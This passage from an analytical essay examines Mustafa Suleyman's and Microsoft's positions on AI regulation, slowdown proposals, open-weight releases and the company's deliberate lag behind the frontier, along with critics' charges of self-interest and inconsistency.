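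Brad Smith, another Microsoft executive, was more specific about the law. In October 2026 he called for global AI safety rules, saying that washing machines and cartons of milk face more safety rules than AI, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules*. He wanted companies to be required to provide an "emergency brake" for halting potentially harmful activity, notify victims when rogue AI agents breach their systems, and file incident reports.

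These obligations would be binding, unlike voluntary standards, but the comparison with washing machines still suggests something milder than the licensing Microsoft supported in 2023. Under ordinary product rules, a manufacturer can generally go into business without first getting the state's approval. Incident reports also reach the authorities only after something has gone wrong. A reporting requirement would have obliged OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but it would not have required anyone to examine the agents beforehand.

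### A slower pace and the charge of self-interest

In September 2026 the proposals for disclosure became mixed up with proposals to slow AI development, and critics asked who would benefit. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company welcomed "deliberate pacing", as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. On 18 September four consumers filed an antitrust complaint in San Francisco against four AI companies, alleging that the push for a slower pace was a horizontal agreement, meaning one between direct competitors, to hold back improvements to their products. Microsoft was not a defendant.

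Suleyman told CNBC the same day that the industry's shift towards safety was responsible, and neither overly alarmist nor self-interested. Constantin found no indication that anyone had asked Suleyman about the lawsuit, so his answer is best read as a reply to the general suspicion. Suleyman counted Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk, Altman, Amodei and himself among those who had come to the same view. Yet Zuckerberg had declined that week to join the proposal for competitors to coordinate, citing concerns about liability and competition that closely matched the plaintiffs' argument.

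An executive's denial of self-interest is weak evidence, because one with selfish motives would say the same. But proving the motive wouldn't show whether the policy is good. A slowdown would help any developer trying to catch up, and it might still be the right policy. Well-meaning companies can also make an agreement that leaves their customers worse off.

The force of the complaint depends on what each proposal would require competitors to agree on. An agreement to release models more slowly is plainly exposed to it. Disclosure to an evaluator, which Suleyman specifically asked for in the Fortune interview, is much less exposed because it need not delay any product. A licence avoids the difficulty because the state imposes it, so the companies have nothing to agree on. But it invites a different charge of self-interest, that established companies are asking the government to keep newcomers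 out. That charge is plausible whenever those companies help to write the conditions.

Suleyman declined to tell Fortune whether Microsoft was involved in any forthcoming safety pact. By 20 September Microsoft had not publicly accepted the coordination proposal. On 29 September Trump held a lunch for technology executives at the White House, where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety accord. Nadella attended, but Microsoft did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026).

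The accord's content was close to what Suleyman had been requesting. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it called for independent assessments, internal controls to monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems, and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called it "morally binding", but it had no penalties or timetable, so it was a voluntary standard.

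Microsoft may have thought the accord too weak. That would fit Nadella's October post on X, in which he argued for stronger industry standards and, in Sunil's reading, appeared to push back against Trump's preference for self-regulation. Microsoft could also have disliked a particular term or preferred not to bind itself. Its absence from the list of signatories doesn't show which. The company has no general objection to voluntary arrangements. In July 2023 it made safety commitments at the White House, and that year it launched the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to share safety practices.

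## Open release, pace of deployment and the charge of inconsistency

Microsoft largely decides for itself whether to publish a model's weights and how fast to build the next one. Both decisions test whether the company follows the caution that Suleyman recommends to others.

### The 2023 case against open release

An open-weight release publishes a model's trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. In *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, Suleyman said he had warned against "naive open source" over a twenty-year horizon. He argued that if companies kept publishing every new generation of frontier models, small groups and perhaps individuals would gain "state-like powers". He compared this to social media, which gave anyone the reach of a newspaper without a publisher's accountability.

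Suleyman exempted the models available in 2023 from his concerns about open release. He did not think that Meta's open-weight Llama 2 had materially raised the risk of catastrophe, and he was glad people could use it. He judged a release by how much danger it added to what already existed, and much of what a malicious user might want from a model at the time was already on the web. He conceded that limiting open release would be "insanely hard". He also admitted to a "total conflict of interest", since he had raised a great deal of money for a company that competed with free models.

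Suleyman's forecast implies a horizon shorter than twenty years. He told Wiblin that he meant models 100 to 10,000 times larger than those at the frontier, and he expected developers to be training models 1,000 times larger within three years. On that forecast, the models he worried about would arrive by about 2026. He also agreed with Wiblin that restrictions should start before the danger arrived.

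### Open weights at Microsoft

Suleyman seems to have said little about open release since he joined Microsoft. In 2023 he worried that freely available models would become too good, but his remarks since joining have been about quality and customers rather than safety. In May 2026 he told Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, why he thought companies were wrong to turn to cheap Chinese open models. He objected to distillation, which means training a model on a larger model's outputs. He said it leaves a model "full of somebody else's knowledge" and often leads to a dead end, and that Microsoft uses "zero distillation".

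Two months later he said that Microsoft was considering open weights for some of its in-house models. According to 观察者网's *真慕了，微软高管琢磨：要不我们也学中国开放吧？* (2026), which credits Nikkei Asia, the interviewer had asked whether Microsoft could match Chinese open-weight models on trust, price and performance. 杨's *AI战略或将转向，报道：中国AI崛起下，微软考虑支持“开放权重”AI模型* reports that Suleyman answered that the company was pragmatic and that its core task was to give customers the best performance. Newsquawk's *Microsoft AI CEO says it is considering offering some of its internally* pointed out that his statement about open weights was not a promise.

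According to 杨, Suleyman also said that the precautionary principle would soon matter more than ever, and that companies must first show they can deliver safe models. He backed a proposal by Demis Hassabis, his DeepMind co-founder, for the American industry to regulate itself. Under the precautionary principle, an open release should require more proof than a hosted one, because a company can't recall published weights. Suleyman doesn't appear to have said whether he would hold open models to a higher standard, or whether the danger he described in 2023 has arrived.

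Microsoft's policy is more definite. On 24 July 2026 it published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asks American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says that Microsoft shepherded the letter and that the 235 companies that signed it clearly wanted to prevent a ban or limits. Because the signatories are companies rather than individuals, the letter is weak evidence of what Suleyman thinks.

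The signatories concede Suleyman's main point from 2023, that a developer loses control of a model's weights after releasing them. They reply that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that many researchers can find flaws in a model they can examine, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. This reply is strongest for cybersecurity, the letter's own example, because the same model can find a vulnerability and help patch it. It is weaker for an engineered pathogen, one of the main fears in *The Coming Wave*, because a hospital with the same model as the attacker would still need months to develop and distribute a vaccine.

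*Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts*, published in The Decoder, offers a commercial explanation for the push. Microsoft earns money by running models on Azure, its cloud service, and a wide choice of models keeps customers there. It also saves money by relying less on OpenAI and Anthropic, and a fragmented market stops any one laboratory from becoming strong enough to threaten it. These motives would explain why Microsoft took the lead, but the security argument could still be right.

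Microsoft has kept its own large models closed. MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters, has been in public preview since August on Microsoft Foundry, the company's developer platform, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026). Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* lists no other distribution channel. labindex's *MAI-Thinking-1* lists the licence as proprietary and reports finding no copy on Hugging Face at release.

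*MAI (Microsoft)*, on systems-analysis.ru, identifies MAI-DS-R1 as the main exception in the MAI family. Microsoft made it by further training a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already released with public weights, so the release did little to spread new capabilities. Microsoft's separate Phi family also includes open-weight versions. The Information described Microsoft's earlier open models as far smaller than the ones Suleyman came to build.

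This pattern fits what he said in 2023, though it would equally fit a company protecting a product. Openly releasing some MAI models might also fit his 2023 statements. According to The Decoder, they perform roughly as well on independent benchmarks as DeepSeek V3.2, which anyone can already download, so by the Llama 2 test their release would add little danger. But each release raises the baseline for judging the next one, so a series of releases could lead to the outcome Suleyman feared even if each one passed the test.

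It would be much harder for Microsoft's best models to pass the test. In 2023 Suleyman expected open models to trail the frontier by two to three years for at least the next five years. Microsoft now says it is only two or three months behind the frontier, so publishing its most capable model would remove most of the lag he expected.

### From a capped contract to a deliberate lag

Suleyman did not call for a general pause in 2023. Wiblin asked how he could expect very capable models within two years but see no need to slow down for about ten. Suleyman stood by the longer timescale and said he saw no evidence that developers had to slow down for fear of a runaway model. He added that Inflection was not trying to build a superintelligence and was not working on autonomy or recursive self-improvement, the two capabilities he had promised to step back from.

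When Suleyman moved to Microsoft, the company's deal with OpenAI limited what he could build, according to Goldman and Kahn's *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (2025). nextgengadgetsai's *Microsoft AI chief says company was “set free” from OpenAI* (2026) describes a threshold measured in FLOPS, here the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Such a cap restricts the size of a training run whatever the model is for. It still allowed large models. Within months of Suleyman's arrival, The Information reported that he was overseeing MAI-1, a model large enough to compete with the best from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

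While the cap was still in force, Suleyman first presented staying behind as a strategy. In an April 2025 interview with CNBC, carried by NBC San Diego, he said Microsoft would play "a very tight second" and build models three or six months after the leaders. He called this "off-frontier" and gave two reasons for it, cost and the chance to concentrate on particular uses. It is hard to tell how much of this was a choice, since the contract limited Microsoft's alternatives.

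The revised OpenAI deal removed the restriction in late 2025, and Suleyman announced the superintelligence team that November. He rejected the idea of a race and expected to wait "a good year or two" for frontier models from the team, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). Microsoft would therefore have been behind for a time, regardless of the pace it preferred.

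In spring 2026 Suleyman was still arguing that there was "an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier", because Microsoft could use preview versions of the best models for its own products and development. Albergotti (2026), in *Microsoft doesn’t mind following the leader on AI*, saw "a generous serving of cope" in this and thought that Suleyman surely wanted to lead. But he thought the strategy could work, because many customers would accept a slightly worse model that cost less to run.

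Microsoft was releasing its own models quickly by then. *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) announced seven of them on 2 June, including MAI-Thinking-1. The "hill-climbing machine" is a pipeline for making each model better than the last. Microsoft's researchers design and run it, so it doesn't by itself amount to recursive self-improvement. At the end of July, *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (Suleyman, 2026) counted more than a dozen new models since the previous quarter. *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft AI, 2026) announced another group in November.

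Much of the motive was independence. Suleyman told Nikkei Asia that a company worth trillions couldn't rely on outside suppliers, and he wants to "eliminate" what Microsoft pays Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays*. Ali Farhadi, who was leading the superintelligence team by August, also called self-sufficiency its long-term mission in an interview for Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026).

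In October Suleyman told staff that Microsoft's new base model, MAI-Base-2, outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the computation to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026). A base model has finished the first stage of training but is not yet a product.

Lichtenberg reported that Suleyman said on 7 December that Microsoft was deliberately two or perhaps three months behind the "absolute frontier" because the cost of being there was "very high". The size of the gap is plausible, since GPT-5.6 was no longer OpenAI's newest model. It is less clear that Microsoft chose to be behind. Suleyman's July post ended with a recruitment pitch that promised "a roadmap to build the world's most powerful AI models", which seems inconsistent with an intention to stay behind.

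### What staying behind restrains

Suleyman gave cost as the reason for the lag, but Lichtenberg places the remark straight after Suleyman's statement that safety is the priority, which makes the lag look like a precaution. "Cost" could include risk, but in April 2025 Suleyman had explained the same strategy by the amount of capital that models require.

Staying behind saves Microsoft money on each model, because other companies pay for the experiments that fail and Microsoft can copy what works. Microsoft can still spend heavily overall. Suleyman told Nikkei Asia that it planned enormous computing clusters over the next few years, and Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience* quotes his estimate that competing at the frontier will cost "hundreds of billions of dollars" over a decade.

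The lag offers some protection against risk. If a new capability turns out to be dangerous, another laboratory will probably find out first, and Microsoft will have two or three months to react. This helps only if the danger becomes apparent within that time, the other laboratory reports it, and Microsoft is willing to stop. The lag does not slow the leaders, and a close follower may push them to go faster. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it profits from frontier models even when its own are behind.

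A company that stays a few months behind the frontier also advances as fast as the frontier does. In his June post, Suleyman expected training computation to grow a thousandfold in three years. At a steady rate, it would grow about 1.5-fold in two months and 1.8-fold in three. If Microsoft's models followed the same curve, the company would be using a little over half the leader's computation at any moment and would reach the thousandfold mark two or three months later. That delay would give society almost no extra time to pass laws and build defences, which take years.

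Businesses can buy frontier AI from Microsoft without waiting for its own models to catch up. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure and uses them in its own products, and Suleyman told Nikkei Asia that it would keep offering OpenAI's or Anthropic's models where those suited customers better.

In the December interview, Suleyman also said that training runs with 1,000 times today's computation were already "baked into the system". He could predict this without wanting it, but Microsoft is one of the companies helping to bring it about. The forecast also makes it harder to apply his rule that developers should not build what they can't align, because he already expects the larger models to be built, though no one yet knows whether they can be aligned.

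A limit on the leading companies would restrain AI development more than one company's lag does. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories report a common measure of progress and agree on limits they would not cross until safety monitoring caught up. The measure, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower scores are better. Suleyman replied the same day that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, apparently the model he had praised in October, had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test. OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8, according to *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026).

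Faisal presents this as the first answer to OpenAI's call for shared limits. According to 界面新闻's *微软AI首席执行官苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (2026), however, Suleyman's full support was for the transparency initiative, and he promised to share progress in pre-training. Publishing a score makes a limit easier to enforce, but it also works as an advertisement, and a company can do it without agreeing to stop at any particular score.

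### Observers on his consistency

Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, considers Suleyman's concern genuine, because Suleyman voiced it long before ChatGPT made the subject popular. He also thinks it suits Microsoft, because business customers need software that does what they expect, and an unpredictable model needs a person to supervise it, which limits what it can automate. He thinks these customers would be happy with "average intelligence with superhuman reliability", in which case work on controlling AI would also improve Microsoft's product.

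While that overlap lasts, it makes Suleyman's commitment more credible, because Microsoft has a reason to pay for control even if its executives stop worrying about catastrophe. The overlap gives much less reason to expect Microsoft to show restraint with a model that is reliable enough to sell but still dangerous if misused.

In the same interview, Suleyman called himself an accelerationist who wants to go as fast as possible, but he thought that accelerating "at all costs" would be "a crazy suicide mission". He accepted that developers would have to give up some capability to keep people in control. These views are consistent, because a person can want speed and still put a condition on it, but they mean that readers of *The Coming Wave* who took him for an opponent of rapid development misjudged him. He told Wiblin in 2023 that calling him a decelerationist was "bananas", given what his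 company was doing.

Open Magazine reports that sceptics doubt whether safety pledges can survive commercial pressure, since Microsoft has to justify its spending to shareholders and rivals have made fewer promises. Suleyman's reply, from a December 2025 interview with Bloomberg, was that Microsoft had a reputation for care because it had been careful. The Open Magazine article is partner content and doesn't name the sceptics, so it is poor evidence of what critics think. But the question is fair, and it can't be fully settled by Microsoft's past conduct, because the company hasn't had to give up a frontier model of its own to keep such a pledge.

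*Microsoft AI Chief Succeeds Where Copilot Does Not*, on the technology site Thurrott, takes a more favourable view. Its author trusts Suleyman because he openly admits what works and what doesn't, including at Microsoft. Suleyman's admission to Wiblin that he has a conflict of interest supports this, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

The charge that Suleyman warns about a technology while selling it predates his job at Microsoft. Wiblin quoted Suleyman's wish in the book for ways of "buying time, slowing down" and asked whether Inflection, which planned to train models up to 100 times larger than GPT-4, was speeding up the race. Suleyman answered that training a larger chatbot was not dangerous in itself, that strong incentives meant others would build the models without him, and that taking part gave him influence. As an example, he cited the voluntary commitments that Inflection and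 six other companies had just signed at the White House. He said people who worry about safety "have to actually make it in practice to prove that it's possible".

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* found this weak. The commenter argued that a chief executive who wanted to minimise the risk of extinction would at least try to get the four or five leading companies to slow down together before calling it hopeless. The commenter added that selling access to a model already spreads much of its power, even if the weights stay private. Suleyman has since publicly called for coordination, which weakens the first criticism. The point about selling access has become stronger, because his division now does so through Foundry, whereas Inflection didn't offer its model to outside developers. Still, a company can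 monitor paying customers and cut off their access.

His argument that others would build the models anyway has also weakened. Inflection had 40 employees, and its withdrawal might well have changed nothing. Microsoft is one of the world's largest buyers of computing power and one of OpenAI's biggest backers, so its decision to slow down would affect other companies' plans. Suleyman told Wiblin that Inflection had deliberately made its chatbot less general and that the chatbot didn't write code. At Microsoft he sells coding models and has a team working towards superintelligence.

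In the book's fourth step, written before he joined Microsoft, Suleyman asks critics of AI to become makers. This is a defence against the charge of inconsistency, because by that standard a responsible critic should work on AI while warning about it. But anyone who builds AI and worries about it can use the same defence, however fast they go, and Suleyman does not say in that step when a maker should refuse to continue.

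Suleyman's experience shows how little an insider may achieve. He told Wiblin that he spent much of his ten years at DeepMind trying to bring in outside oversight. Google eventually set up an ethics board with nine independent members, who had no legal power to block anything. The board collapsed within a week in a dispute over one member. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then lost interest in turning DeepMind into a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected. "Naturally, power doesn't want that," he said of such oversight. He has more authority at Microsoft and has pledged to halt any system that might escape control, but he doesn't appear to have named one that Microsoft has stopped or delayed for that reason.
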